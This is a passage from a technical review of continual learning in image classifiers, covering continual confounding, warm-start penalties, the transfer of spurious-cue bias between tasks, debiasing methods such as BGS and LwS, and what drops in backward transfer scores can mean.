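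They use the term continual confounding for sequences like these, in which each task has a cue and the cues differ between tasks.

### Results on the disjoint tasks

Busch and colleagues compared eleven training procedures, running each with five random seeds. The methods with a memory buffer could store 100 images. With experience replay, ResNet-18 scored 100.0, 99.6 and 100.0 per cent on the three disjoint tasks just after learning each one. At the end it still scored 100.0 on task 1 and 99.6 on task 2. Its average accuracy (ACC) and backward transfer (BWT) are therefore

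$$\text{ACC}=\frac{100.0+99.6+100.0}{3}=99.9\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac{(100.0-100.0)+(99.6-99.6)}{2}=0$$

The next table gives the same scores for eight of the procedures, calculated from the published accuracies, with BWT rounded to whole points. "Unconf." is accuracy on the unconfounded test images. Progressive networks add a new subnetwork and output layer for each task. The shuffled procedure is like cumulative training, except that the experimenters first randomly divided all the images among the three stages.

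| ResNet-18 | Disjoint ACC | Disjoint BWT | Disjoint unconf. | Strict ACC | Strict BWT | Strict unconf. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71.2 | −39 | 48.1 | 66.0 | −51 | 50.0 |
| EWC | 70.2 | −45 | 47.7 | 66.0 | −51 | 50.0 |
| Experience replay | 99.9 | 0 | 50.1 | 70.2 | −42 | 51.0 |
| Dark experience replay | 99.1 | −1 | 50.2 | 68.3 | −45 | 49.1 |
| Progressive networks | 99.9 | 0 | 47.9 | 99.9 | 0 | 49.2 |
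| Cumulative | 100.0 | 0 | 49.9 | 88.6 | −5 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled | 99.9 | 0 | 50.0 | 95.7 | +9 | 89.5 |
| Joint | 100.0 | n/a | 50.0 | 98.8 | n/a | 95.7 |

The 2025 version of the paper by Busch and colleagues added progressive networks and the shuffled procedure to the 2024 version. The figures for the procedures that appear in both versions are the same.

On the disjoint data, ACC separates the methods that forget from those that don't, with a gap of almost 30 points between fine-tuning and replay. Unconfounded accuracy hardly varies between methods. Even joint training scores 50.0 per cent, so the order of the tasks can't be causing this failure. The disjoint data contain an easy rule that works on all the training data, and methods for preventing forgetting do nothing to make the network learn a different one.

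The networks' answers on the unconfounded images followed a pattern, even though their overall accuracy was about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Busch and colleagues separated these results into positive and negative images. After task 1, accuracy on each group was around 50 per cent, roughly what a network that checks for blue would score, since four randomly coloured objects include a blue one about 41 per cent of the time. After tasks 2 and 3, the networks classified almost every unconfounded image as positive, so they got nearly all the positive images right and nearly all the negative ones wrong, which averages out at about 50 per cent.

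That pattern fits the any-cue rule, because four random objects include a metal one about 94 per cent of the time. It would also fit a network that used only the latest cue, since large objects are about as common. But such a network would fail the disjoint test for task 1, where nothing is large. The fine-tuned network did fail it, scoring 50.0, while the replay network scored 100.0. The replay network must have kept some way of recognising the task 1 positives, and the any-cue rule is the simplest candidate.

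The experimenters also trained a neuro-symbolic model, in which one component extracts each object's properties and a second learns to classify the resulting list. The second component receives accurate information about both shape and colour, so shapes are no harder for it to detect. It still failed in the same way on the disjoint data, with 50.7 per cent accuracy on unconfounded images after either replay or joint training. Visual prominence therefore probably doesn't fully explain why the networks relied on the confounding features. Simplicity may also matter, since "contains something blue" involves one property of one object, while the true rule involves two objects and three properties.

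### Results on the strict tasks

On the strict data, the replay network's accuracy fell to 54.6 per cent on task 1 and 59.6 per cent on task 2 by the end of training. The cues now conflict, so a network that learns to rely on "metal" in task 2 will misclassify many task 1 images, where metal objects appear at random.

The buffer may also have been too small to correct this. It held 100 images, less than 1 per cent of the 12,000 training images from the first two tasks, and Busch and colleagues expect larger buffers to give results between those of replay and cumulative training. The other methods they tested did no better on unconfounded images. Accuracy was 49.5 per cent with a buffer balanced across labels and cues, and 49.3 per cent with replayed images from a generative model.

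Progressive networks avoided the conflict because they are given the task identity and can keep a separate rule for each task. They had an ACC of 99.9 and a BWT of 0 on the strict data too, but scored 49.2 per cent on unconfounded images. So contradictory cues show up as forgetting only if the tasks have to share a rule.

With joint training, by contrast, the network reached 95.7 per cent on unconfounded images, close to the 97.0 per cent it reached when trained on such images directly. Each strict task has a cue that solves it perfectly, but no single cue solves all three, and the network mostly learned the true rule. Its accuracy was also higher than the roughly 82 per cent it could have reached by accepting any image with either the right shapes or all three cues together.

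Cumulative training ended at 72.6 per cent. It started with the 6,000 training images of task 1, then added those of task 2, and by the third stage used the same 18,000 images as joint training. Busch and colleagues call this insidious continual confounding, meaning that a network can learn the true rule when it has all the data from the start but not when the data arrive in sequence.

They explain this by what a continual learner retains. If the network solved task 1 by looking for blue, it preserves "blue" and discards whatever it might have learned about shapes. It then lacks the information needed to learn the true rule later, and the tasks look inconsistent. This explanation makes sense for a method that keeps only weights or a few old images, but it doesn't explain the cumulative result, because there the network still has every image.

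Cumulative training falls 23 points short, so it is a poor upper bound for these tasks. A replay method that matched it would look ideal by the usual standard but would still misclassify more than a quarter of the unconfounded images.

### A rival explanation

At the third stage, cumulative and joint training use the same images and the same kind of network, but the cumulative network starts with weights from tasks 1 and 2, while the joint network starts with random weights. The harm must therefore come from the earlier training. The cues may not be responsible, because continuing from old weights can reduce accuracy even when the data contain no planted cues.

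Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, demonstrated this with ordinary photographs. They split a dataset randomly in two, trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, and then continued on the whole set. This is called a warm start. Another network trained on the whole set from random weights. Both fitted the training images almost perfectly, but the warm-started network usually did worse on new ones. The results for ResNet-18 with Adam, a common optimisation method, were as follows:

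| Dataset | Random start | Warm start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 | −3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes) | 41.4 | 35.0 | −6.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6 | 93.5 | −0.1 |

The ConCon experiments are unusually close to Ash and Adams's, since Busch and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. Ash and Adams found that a few passes through the first portion of data were enough to cause the penalty, and that the penalty grew when this portion was smaller. Cumulative training on ConCon begins with a third of the data rather than half. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size removed the penalty, but those networks took about as long to train as new ones, and their final weights had little relation to their starting weights.

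Cumulative training on the strict data shows the same pattern. The network ended with 99.7 per cent accuracy on its training images but averaged only 88.6 per cent on new images from the same three tasks, where the cues were still present. Joint training averaged 98.8 per cent on those new images. If the cumulative network had learned to rely on the three cues, it should have done well on them too. Busch and colleagues acknowledge that it overfitted severely, meaning that it learned details of its training images that did not carry over to new ones. Part of what they attribute to confounding therefore looks like overfitting.

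The shuffled procedure helps to measure how large that part is. It also trains in three stages and continues from earlier weights, but each stage contains a random mixture of the three strict tasks, much as in the experiment of Ash and Adams. No single cue works within a stage. The 23.1-point difference between joint and cumulative training can then be divided in two:

$$\underbrace{95.7-89.5}_{6.2:\ \text{training in stages}}\;+\;\underbrace{89.5-72.6}_{16.9:\ \text{one cue per stage}}\;=\;23.1$$

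A warm-start penalty can account for the 6.2 points, which is about the size of the penalty Ash and Adams found on CIFAR-100. The 6.2 figure is somewhat uncertain because the shuffled results had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs. The other 16.9 points are well beyond the variation between runs, and a penalty that applies regardless of the data can't explain them because it affected both networks. The penalty also can't explain any of the disjoint results, because joint training failed there without a warm start.

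The control is imperfect because grouping the images by cue makes the cue informative but also makes the stages differ more than random batches would. A further control could give each task a property equally common in its positive and negative images, such as a blue object in every image of task 1. The data would then change from stage to stage without offering a shortcut. Busch and colleagues did not run this test, so some of the 16.9 points may be due to the abrupt changes themselves. This is plausible, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks have less trouble adapting when data change gradually.

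The neuro-symbolic model also fits poorly with a strong version of either account. On the strict data, it reached 70.8 per cent on unconfounded images after joint training, 70.1 after shuffled training and 69.9 after cumulative training. It had solved task 1 almost perfectly, and the replay and fine-tuning results suggest that it used the cue, yet starting that way barely lowered its final accuracy. Its scores were well below the 80.3 per cent it reached when trained on unconfounded images, so there was less room for a gap to appear. Even so, the insidious form of confounding appeared clearly in only one of the two models.

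### What later work on warm starts adds

Researchers disagree about how general the warm-start penalty is. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* finds no penalty under standard training practices such as data augmentation, which varies the training images, for example by cropping or flipping them. Ash and Adams used no augmentation, and Busch and colleagues mention none in their description of training. A penalty therefore remains plausible for ConCon, even if better practice would remove it.

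There are also competing accounts of the cause. *DASH* attributes the problem to memorised noise when the data distribution stays the same. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, emphasise how readily a network can replace its early features. As training proceeds, the weights tend to grow, and an update of a given size then changes them proportionally less. For optimisers like Adam, the effective learning rate is approximately

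$$\tilde{\eta}=\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ the overall size of the weights. If the weights triple in size, the effective rate falls to a third. Lyle and colleagues kept the size of the weights under control and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. On CIFAR-10, networks that had begun with 10 or 50 per cent of the images then ended with the same accuracy as those that had begun with all of them.

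This suggests a way to combine the two explanations of the ConCon result. The cue may determine which rule the network learns in task 1, and the network's reduced ability to change its features may make that rule hard to replace when later images contradict it. The network might then memorise those images as exceptions, which would explain its near-perfect training accuracy and poor results on unseen images.

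Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, provides some indirect support. He trained ResNet-18 first on only 1,000 photographs and then on a full dataset, and found that resetting the learning rate to its initial value eliminated the warm-start penalty. In another experiment, he corrupted the images of some classes during the first phase, then switched to clean ones. The corruption was in effect a cue, since it revealed which group of classes an image belonged to. After the switch, the network often confused the previously corrupted classes with the always-clean ones, but did not confuse the always-clean classes with one another. Pawlak concludes that resetting the learning rate is less effective against this class-specific damage. The effects of biased early data may therefore be harder to reverse than those of scarce early data.

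A direct test on ConCon would be easy to run. Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb. Before each new stage, it multiplies all the weights by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. If applying it to the strict tasks raised cumulative training from 72.6 per cent to near 95.7, the early cue would matter mainly because the network had become slow to change. If the score stayed well below the shuffled network's 89.5, the attraction of the cue would explain more of the shortfall than the network's slowness to change.

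### Photographs

Busch and colleagues looked for the same effect in ImageNet photographs. They trained ResNet-18 on arctic foxes and jellyfish, then added broccoli and snowmobiles, then tiger sharks and tree frogs. Each class is typically white, blue or green. Cumulative training reached 89.3 per cent accuracy and joint training 91.7. The researchers suspect that the network learned to rely on colour in the first task, when white and blue were enough to separate the two classes.

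A larger experiment used 24 kinds of animal and object, grouped into six classes by approximate colour and by whether they had four legs. The gap was wider:

| Accuracy after all three tasks | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 76.3 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| Joint | 83.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 |

The average difference is 5.6 points, and most of it comes from the classes that the cumulative network learned first. Either early reliance on colour or early memorisation of those images could produce this pattern. Colour was also a loose cue, since the "green" class consisted of cheetahs, deer, lions and leopards.

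Neither ImageNet experiment included a shuffled control or a test with altered colours. Their gaps of 2.4 and 5.6 points are similar in size to the warm-start penalties that Ash and Adams measured on randomly divided photographs, so the rival explanation can explain both gaps without colour. Converting the test photographs to greyscale would be a simple first check.

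## How reliance on a cue passes between tasks

Every ConCon task has its own cue, so those experiments cannot show how a cue in one task affects tasks that have none. Suppose January's cars are nearly all red and its bikes nearly all white, while February's photographs show every combination of colour and vehicle. A classifier trained only on February would be unlikely to rely on colour, but one trained on January first might continue to do so. Lee and colleagues call this forward transfer of bias. In backward transfer of bias, a cue learned in a later task changes the classifier's answers on an earlier one.

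### Cues that survive fine-tuning

The idea comes from research on pretrained networks. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained ResNet-18 on the result, and then adapted the network to other datasets without the squares. Pasting the square onto the new test images made more of this network's correct answers wrong than it did for a network pretrained on clean pictures.

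A linear classifier shows how this can happen. It gives each property of the input a weight, and every training step changes the weights by a multiple of the input itself:

$$\Delta w\;\propto\;\big(y-\sigma(w\cdot x)\big)\,x$$

Here x is the image, y is its label (0 or 1) and σ(w·x) is the predicted probability that the label is 1. If a property equals zero in every new image, its weight never changes. Suppose the January classifier puts a large weight on the difference between red and green brightness, and February's cameras record only in black and white. That difference is zero in every February photograph, so the weight stays the same however long the engineers train. February's accuracy doesn't reveal this weight, which will affect predictions again as soon as the colour cameras return.

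Deep networks follow this pattern less strictly. Salman and colleagues found that retraining all the layers removed more of the reliance than retraining only the last one, and that most other architectures lost more of it than ResNet-18 did. When they added the yellow square evenly across all classes of the new dataset, so that it did not help predict the class, retraining all the layers removed the reliance, but some remained after retraining only the last layer.

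Reliance on a natural cue, gender, was harder to remove. The team trained a network to tell old faces from young ones using 4,000 faces of old men, 1,000 of old women, 1,000 of young men and 4,000 of young women, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 of each. It remained more sensitive to gender than a network pretrained on balanced faces, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. Reliance on cues also carried over from unmodified ImageNet. Networks fine-tuned from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 changed their predictions when the team overlaid a chain-link pattern or a yellow disc, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not.

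Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that networks inherit biases, but relatively small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with little loss of performance. To use this remedy, engineers must know what the cue is and have pictures that break the pattern. Continual learning makes the remedy harder to apply, because methods that reduce forgetting also hinder the changes that would correct the model.

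### Making one task more biased

To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained the same sequence of tasks twice. In one version, task 1 had no cue, and in the other it had a strong one. Task 2 was identical in both and had no cue, so a consistent difference in how the two networks treated task 2 must come from task 1. For backward transfer they varied task 2 and tested on task 1. They used three datasets, one for each of the standard settings:

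| Dataset | Setting | Classes | Cue | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | Task-incremental | Ten new kinds of object per task | Half the classes are mostly in colour, the rest mostly in greyscale | BMR |
| CelebA | Domain-incremental | Young or not young | Gender | DCA |
| Split ImageNet-100C | Class-incremental | Ten new kinds of object per task | Visual noise, mostly in one class per task | BMR |

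The researchers set the strength of the cue at seven levels, from 0 to 6. In a CelebA task at level 6, the training data contain 4,950 young women and 50 young men, and these numbers are reversed for older faces. At level 0, each of the four groups has 2,500 faces.

BMR is the share of correct answers that become wrong when only the cue changes, so every CIFAR and ImageNet test photograph has a greyscale or noisy twin. For CelebA, the researchers instead used the accuracy gap between groups, or difference of classwise accuracy (DCA):

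$$\text{DCA}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{a,a'}\left|A_{y,a}-A_{y,a'}\right|$$

Y is the set of classes, and A_{y,a} is the accuracy on images of class y in group a. If the street classifier recognises 95% of red cars, 75% of white cars, 70% of red bikes and 90% of white bikes, both classes have a gap of 20 points, so DCA is 20. Calculating DCA requires a group label for every test image and enough examples of the rare groups, but no edited images.

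DCA is also harder to interpret. A gap might arise because white cars are harder to recognise for some other reason, such as glare. And the gap can be zero even when individual answers depend on paint, if the classifier recognises some cars only in red and an equal number only in white.

The methods differ in how strongly they protect old tasks, so the researchers compared networks with a similar balance between stability and plasticity. They measured this balance as forgetting minus intransigence (the accuracy lost on new tasks compared with fine-tuning), rescaled to run from 0 to 100 for each method. Low values mean a method favours stability. They moved each method along this scale by varying the size of the replay buffer or the strength of a penalty.

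### Stability carries cues forward, plasticity carries them back

Under plain fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100S, the network that had first learned the biased task had a BMR of 11.53 per cent on task 2, against 10.72 per cent for the other network. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of forward transfer, but it is weak evidence by itself. The figures are averages of four runs, and BMR had standard deviations between 0.4 and 11.2 points in the team's ten-task experiments on the same dataset. Even without a biased task, about a tenth of correct answers changed when colour was added or removed, so the difference between the two networks matters more than either figure.

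The effect was larger with every method designed to prevent forgetting, and it mostly grew as the method favoured stability. Backward transfer instead grew with plasticity and was strongest under fine-tuning. PackNet had none, because it freezes the weights used for earlier tasks. Making a network more plastic therefore reduces its reliance on old cues in new tasks but increases its use of new cues on old tasks, and making it more stable does the opposite.

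The pattern also appeared with a milder colour cue, and with frost instead of random noise. The two networks differed more when task 2 had its own colour cue, perhaps because a network that already relies on colour learns the next colour cue more easily. The team found similar tendencies in satellite images, where the cue was the continent, and in pairs of sentences, where negation words such as "never" were a cue that one sentence contradicted the other.

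In an earlier version of the work, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023), Lee, Jung and Moon found exceptions. Gender bias did not transfer forward under plain fine-tuning on CelebA. They also tested a cue that occurs naturally in ImageNet, where most pictures of cartons carry a watermark. In the class-incremental setting, learning the carton class second did not raise BMR on task 1. They suspected that class-incremental networks favour recently learned classes strongly enough to mask any effect of the watermark. In the later experiments, BMR could not be calculated for the fine-tuned network in this setting, because the network assigned every task 1 image to a task 2 class and so had no correct answers left to flip.

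Lee and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly a network represents two sets of inputs, to compare responses to colour and greyscale versions of the task 2 images in the layer before the output. With EWC, similarity fell as the penalty on changing weights became stronger and as task 1 became more biased. This agrees with the BMR results, although a network can represent colour without using it to choose an answer.

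### Equal accuracy, different reliance

The networks in each comparison had similar accuracy on Split CIFAR-100S and Split ImageNet-100C, even when their BMR differed widely. On CelebA, accuracy differed in the same direction as DCA, but by less.

Two classifiers can have the same average accuracy but rely on a cue to different degrees, even when half the test images have the cue changed, as in the first two datasets. Suppose two classifiers see 100 pictures, each in colour and in greyscale. The first gets both versions right for 65 pictures and only one version right for 10. The second gets both right for 50 and only one right for 40. Each has 140 correct answers out of 200, an accuracy of 70 per cent. But changing the colour makes 10 of the first classifier's correct answers wrong and 40 of the second's, so their BMRs are 7 and 29 per cent.

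When every image has a twin, accuracy and BMR can be combined into a more useful number:

$$\text{share of pictures right in both versions}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{BMR})$$

This gives 65 per cent for one classifier and 50 per cent for the other. Unlike BMR alone, the score is zero for a model that gets everything wrong. A model that ignores its input can still score above zero by happening to be right, so it needs to be compared with the score from guessing.

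### Longer sequences

Training on unbiased tasks in between does not reliably remove a network's reliance on the cue. Lee and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks, of which only the first was biased. BMR on the tenth task was mostly higher than when all ten were unbiased, particularly for methods that favoured stability. When only the tenth task was biased, BMR on the first was also mostly higher, especially under high plasticity. Accuracy was again about the same with or without the biased task.

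The researchers trained models with LwF on sequences of five tasks and added a colour cue to between zero and four of the first four. BMR on the unbiased fifth task rose with the number of biased tasks before it.

Networks can come to rely on more than one cue at once. When gender was the cue in task 1 and smiling in task 2, networks mostly had larger accuracy gaps on task 3 for both attributes. But for smiling, LwF and EWC showed the largest effect at an intermediate level of stability. This is probably because stability increases forward transfer only of cues the network has learned, and a very stable network barely learns the smiling cue in task 2.

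### Whether shortcuts transfer poorly

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning*. They argue that shortcut features transfer less than other features and lead to more forgetting. They trained their networks online, using each new image only once unless it entered the replay buffer.

In one experiment, a network with replay learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart, then 2 and 3. When each digit had its own colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, the network learned the second task more slowly and forgot the first faster than with ordinary digits. Kim and colleagues attribute the forgetting to red or green becoming a sign of a 2 or a 3. Their theoretical argument similarly assumes that the cue reappears in the next task but no longer separates the classes. Under that assumption, poor transfer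 follows from how the tasks relate to each other, and it would not follow if red kept the same meaning.

The team also compared networks trained on photographs of only backgrounds with networks trained on photographs of only objects. After one task, average accuracy was 54.4 per cent with backgrounds and 54.0 per cent with objects. After four tasks, it was 16.3 per cent with backgrounds and 21.2 per cent with objects. The difference was only 0.7 points when the networks learned all the classes together, so sequential training seems to make backgrounds a particularly poor basis for classification.

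These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who measured how far answers depend on a cue, whereas Kim and colleagues measured accuracy and forgetting. A network can continue to rely on colour and do worse because of it. What happens depends on whether the cue recurs and what it then indicates:

| The cue in the next task | Likely result | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present and still useful | Accuracy stays high and reliance persists or grows | Lee and colleagues, with cues in both tasks |
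| Present but uninformative | Reliance persists, especially in stable networks | Lee and colleagues, with an unbiased second task |
| Present but linked to other labels | Slower learning and more forgetting | Kim and colleagues, with coloured digits |
| Absent | No visible effect until the cue returns | Salman and colleagues, with the yellow square |

The ConCon results also fit this account, since the replay network forgot nothing when the cues were compatible and a great deal when they conflicted.

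One apparent conflict remains in the second row. If Kim and colleagues are right, learning should slow whenever an old cue stops being useful, yet Lee and colleagues found similar accuracy. Training time may explain this. The CIFAR networks were trained for 70 passes through each task, enough to recover from a poor start, while the online networks were trained for one. Repeating either experiment with different numbers of passes would test this.

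Kim and colleagues also proposed DropTop as a remedy. During training, it blanks out some of the most strongly activated parts of the network's early feature map, on the assumption that shortcuts produce the strongest activations. It adjusts how much to remove for each class based on which setting reduces the training loss faster. The method needs no information about the cue.

DropTop improved accuracy but did little to reduce reliance on backgrounds. With experience replay, average accuracy rose from 46.1 to 48.9 per cent on ordinary test photographs and from 32.8 to 35.9 on photographs with the background removed. Removing the background therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points without DropTop and 13.0 with it. Across the five replay methods tested, the average drop shrank only from 9.4 to 9.1 points, so most of the gain looks like a general improvement in learning.

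### Choosing a method by its accuracy

Lee and colleagues also compared methods on eight CelebA tasks without adjusting the strength of the cue. The networks had to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue. The right-hand columns show results after applying a remedy called group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS). MAS, like EWC, penalises changes to important weights. ER, DER and BGS could store 320 images.

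| Method | Accuracy | DCA | Accuracy with BGS | DCA with BGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 95.54 | 29.41 | 94.21 | 23.12 |
| MAS | 95.07 | 26.83 | 90.92 | 17.43 |
| EWC | 94.99 | 28.41 | 89.66 | 16.65 |
| ER | 94.88 | 27.31 | 94.67 | 24.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.56 | 27.00 | 94.09 | 24.99 |
| DER | 94.51 | 26.28 | 94.76 | 28.16 |

Without BGS, LwF has both the highest accuracy and the largest gap between men and women, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the method with the worst DCA. The exact ranking is uncertain because the differences in DCA are only about as large as the variation between runs. But all six methods clearly had gaps of more than 26 points, despite accuracies of about 95 per cent. Accuracy can stay high despite such a gap because blond men are rare in CelebA. If ten of a thousand faces were blond men, getting all ten wrong would lower accuracy by only one percentage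 point.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced examples

Removing the bias after each task can damage what the network learned earlier. In a preliminary study in *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) trained networks on an unbiased task and then a biased one, applying a standard debiasing method to the second. The accuracy gap on the second task shrank, but accuracy on the first fell sharply.

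BGS handles all tasks together. While the network learns with any continual learning method, BGS fills a buffer with equal numbers of images from every combination of task, class and group. Once the buffer is full, each new image from an under-represented combination replaces one from the combination with the most images. At the end, BGS retrains only the last layer on the buffer. The eight CelebA tasks give 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, so a buffer of 320 images holds ten of each, including ten blond men per task.

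On CelebA, BGS reduced the gap for five of the six methods in the table, but also lowered accuracy somewhat. For LwF, the gap fell by 6.3 points and accuracy by 1.3. For EWC, the gap fell by 11.8 points and accuracy by 5.3. For DER, the gap increased slightly, by less than the variation between runs.

The trade-off was better on Split CIFAR-100S. With a buffer of 2,000 images, LwF's accuracy rose from 67.81 to 70.80 per cent and its BMR fell from 28.25 to 17.97. By the formula above, the share of pictures it classified correctly in both versions rose from about 49 to 58 per cent. Experience replay lost 1.6 points of accuracy on this dataset, but its share rose from about 51 to 54 per cent. The test set probably contributes to the contrast with CelebA. Half the CIFAR test images break the training pattern, so relying less on colour helps accuracy more.

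Lee and colleagues acknowledge that retraining the last layer may leave biased features in the rest of the network. Salman and colleagues had found the same weakness when they balanced the new data but retrained only the last layer. One BGS result is consistent with this. BGS retrained all the layers for iCaRL, a method that classifies images by comparing them with stored examples. This cut BMR by 22 to 23 points on Split ImageNet-100C, compared with 7 to 13 for the other methods. The comparison is only suggestive because iCaRL also classifies images differently from the other methods.

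Biased features could also affect later tasks. *BiasFlow* (2026) tested this by freezing a network trained to recognise blond hair and adding a new last layer to recognise smiling. With a method that reduced the network's sensitivity to gender before it was frozen, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 74.0 to 79.6 per cent, and the disparity between groups fell from 9.5 to 5.5 points. *BiasFlow* describes the transfer results as mixed and does not claim to have established the cause.

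### Balancing without group labels

BGS requires a group label for each training image, so someone must already know the cue. It is also hard to apply when there are several cues or when a cue varies continuously, like brightness. *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* (Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Learning without Shortcuts (LwS) to avoid the need for these labels.

LwS uses the network's errors to find exceptions, because a network that has begun to rely on a cue makes larger errors on images that break the pattern than on images that fit it. After five passes through a task, LwS records the loss on each image, divides the range of losses into equal intervals, and gives each interval the same space in the replay buffer. During training, it also groups similar images and gives more weight to groups with large errors.

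The researchers tested it on eight facial attributes, with gender as a 95 per cent reliable cue, and on detecting tumours in tissue images, with the hospital as the cue. Each cell below gives accuracy on each task's worst-served group, averaged over tasks, followed by overall average accuracy. DER++ is a version of dark experience replay that also stores labels.

| Method | Faces: worst group / average | Tumours: worst group / average |
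|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 14.9 / 60.1 | 48.5 / 85.8 |
| DER++ | 21.8 / 61.3 | 53.4 / 82.6 |
| BGS, with group labels | 55.7 / 74.6 | 77.6 / 91.9 |
| LwS, without group labels | 58.8 / 71.4 | 80.4 / 92.5 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent in every group, so DER++'s 21.8 per cent on faces means it was systematically wrong about people who broke the pattern, as expected if it relied on gender. LwS largely corrected this, although its worst-group accuracy on faces was still only modestly above chance. On a second set of eight facial attributes, LwS reached 50.9 per cent, compared with 56.6 per cent for BGS.

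Ordinary replay helped little because a random buffer reproduces the cue. With 1,024 images shared among eight tasks, each task gets 128, of which only about six are exceptions to a cue that holds 95 per cent of the time. When Capitani and colleagues replaced the loss-based buffer in LwS with a random one, worst-group accuracy on the first set of faces fell from 57.0 to 17.9 per cent. Selecting images by their loss risks storing mislabelled or blurred photographs, which also produce large errors. Neither the LwS nor the BGS buffer could correct a cue that works perfectly, as in ConCon, because there would be no exceptions to store.

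Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) take another approach with BiasPruner, which treats some forgetting as useful and discards misleading correlations. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) includes BiasPruner and BGS in its experiments, and introduces a method that directs the network's attention to meaningful parts of the image. It notes that standard continual learning protocols do not assess reliance on misleading features, and reports that its method does better than several general-purpose methods on noisy ImageNet pictures and on a dataset where skin tone is the cue. However, it measures reliance on these features by accuracy, which can be the same for two networks with very different BMRs.

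## What a fall in accuracy on earlier tasks can mean

Researchers usually read a negative backward transfer (BWT) score as forgetting, meaning that training on the new task overwrote something the model had learned. Accuracy can also fall because a feature that was enough to tell one task's classes apart is no longer enough when more classes are added. For example, four wheels no longer identify a car once the street classifier learns buses and trams in February, even if it detects wheels as well as before.

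BWT does not distinguish between these two causes. The invented figures below show accuracy on January's photographs for two classifiers, each with a BWT of −35:

| Accuracy on January's photographs | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| After January, choosing between car and bike | 95 | 95 |
| After February, choosing among all four vehicles | 60 | 60 |
| After February, choosing only between car and bike | 94 | 62 |

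The last row requires no new photographs. The engineers ignore the outputs for bus and tram and take the higher of the other two. If W is the accuracy they get this way, the fall splits into two parts:

$$R_{1,1}-R_{2,1}=\underbrace{(R_{1,1}-W)}_{\text{lost within the task}}+\underbrace{(W-R_{2,1})}_{\text{confusion with new classes}}$$

Classifier A lost 1 point within the task and 34 points to confusion with buses and trams. Classifier B lost 33 points within the task and 2 to confusion with buses and trams, so it has lost most of its ability to tell cars from bikes.

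*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) contains a real case that resembles classifier A, although the cause may be different. A network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then learned 5 to 9 with EWC, which penalises changes to important weights. When tested on the old digits, it assigned 98.7 per cent of them to new classes, but it got 84.4 per cent right when it had to choose among the old classes only. The scores for the new digits had become too high. Penalising changes to the relevant outputs instead of the weights removed the confusion entirely.

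In the domain-incremental setting no new classes arrive, but a feature that predicted the class in one task can stop predicting it in the next. *Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) gives the example of a first task with blue cars and yellow bikes and a second with yellow cars and blue bikes. A classifier that follows colour and adapts to the second task will get nearly everything in the first one wrong, which gives a BWT close to −100. On grey vehicles it would have scored about 50 per cent throughout. A fall that appears on ordinary test photographs but not on cue-removed ones therefore suggests that the classifier lost a cue, provided that it scored well above chance without the cue before the fall, since otherwise it had no other useful features to lose.

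### A network that cannot forget

Lesort tested the second cause by making the first impossible. He froze image networks already trained on other photographs, so each picture produced the same features throughout the experiment. He then took four datasets, CIFAR-10, CUB200 (bird species), Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets, and divided each into five tasks with different classes.

For each task, he trained a linear layer that scores every class using a weighted sum of the features. Training compared scores only among the current task's classes. He froze each task's weights before starting the next, so later training could not change earlier scores.

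He scored the finished classifier twice. First it chose only among the classes of the picture's own task (two on CIFAR-10), and then among all the classes in the dataset (ten). The weights were identical both times, so any difference between the results comes from the choice of classes. BWT is exactly zero under the first scoring. Under the second, it can only be zero or negative, because the outputs for earlier tasks are frozen and adding new outputs can make correct answers wrong but can't fix wrong ones.

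A lower score over all classes would be unsurprising, since ten options leave more room for error than two. To estimate how much of the gap this explains, Lesort used a nearest-mean classifier, which averages the features of each class and assigns a picture to the class with the closest average. It does not learn which features separate the classes of a task. The comparison of interest is

$$\text{excess gap}=\left(A_{\text{task}}-A_{\text{all}}\right)_{\text{linear}}-\left(A_{\text{task}}-A_{\text{all}}\right)_{\text{nearest mean}}$$

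where A is accuracy within tasks or over all classes.

His other control concerned the size of the scores. A layer trained on birds 1 to 40 might produce larger numbers than one trained on birds 41 to 80, and would then win too often. The score for class i is

$$o_i=\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert A_i\rVert\cos(z,A_i)+b_i$$

where z is the list of features, A_i the weights for the class and b_i a constant. The weight-normalised layer omits ‖A_i‖ and b_i, which leaves only the length of z, the same for every class, and the angle between the features and the weights.

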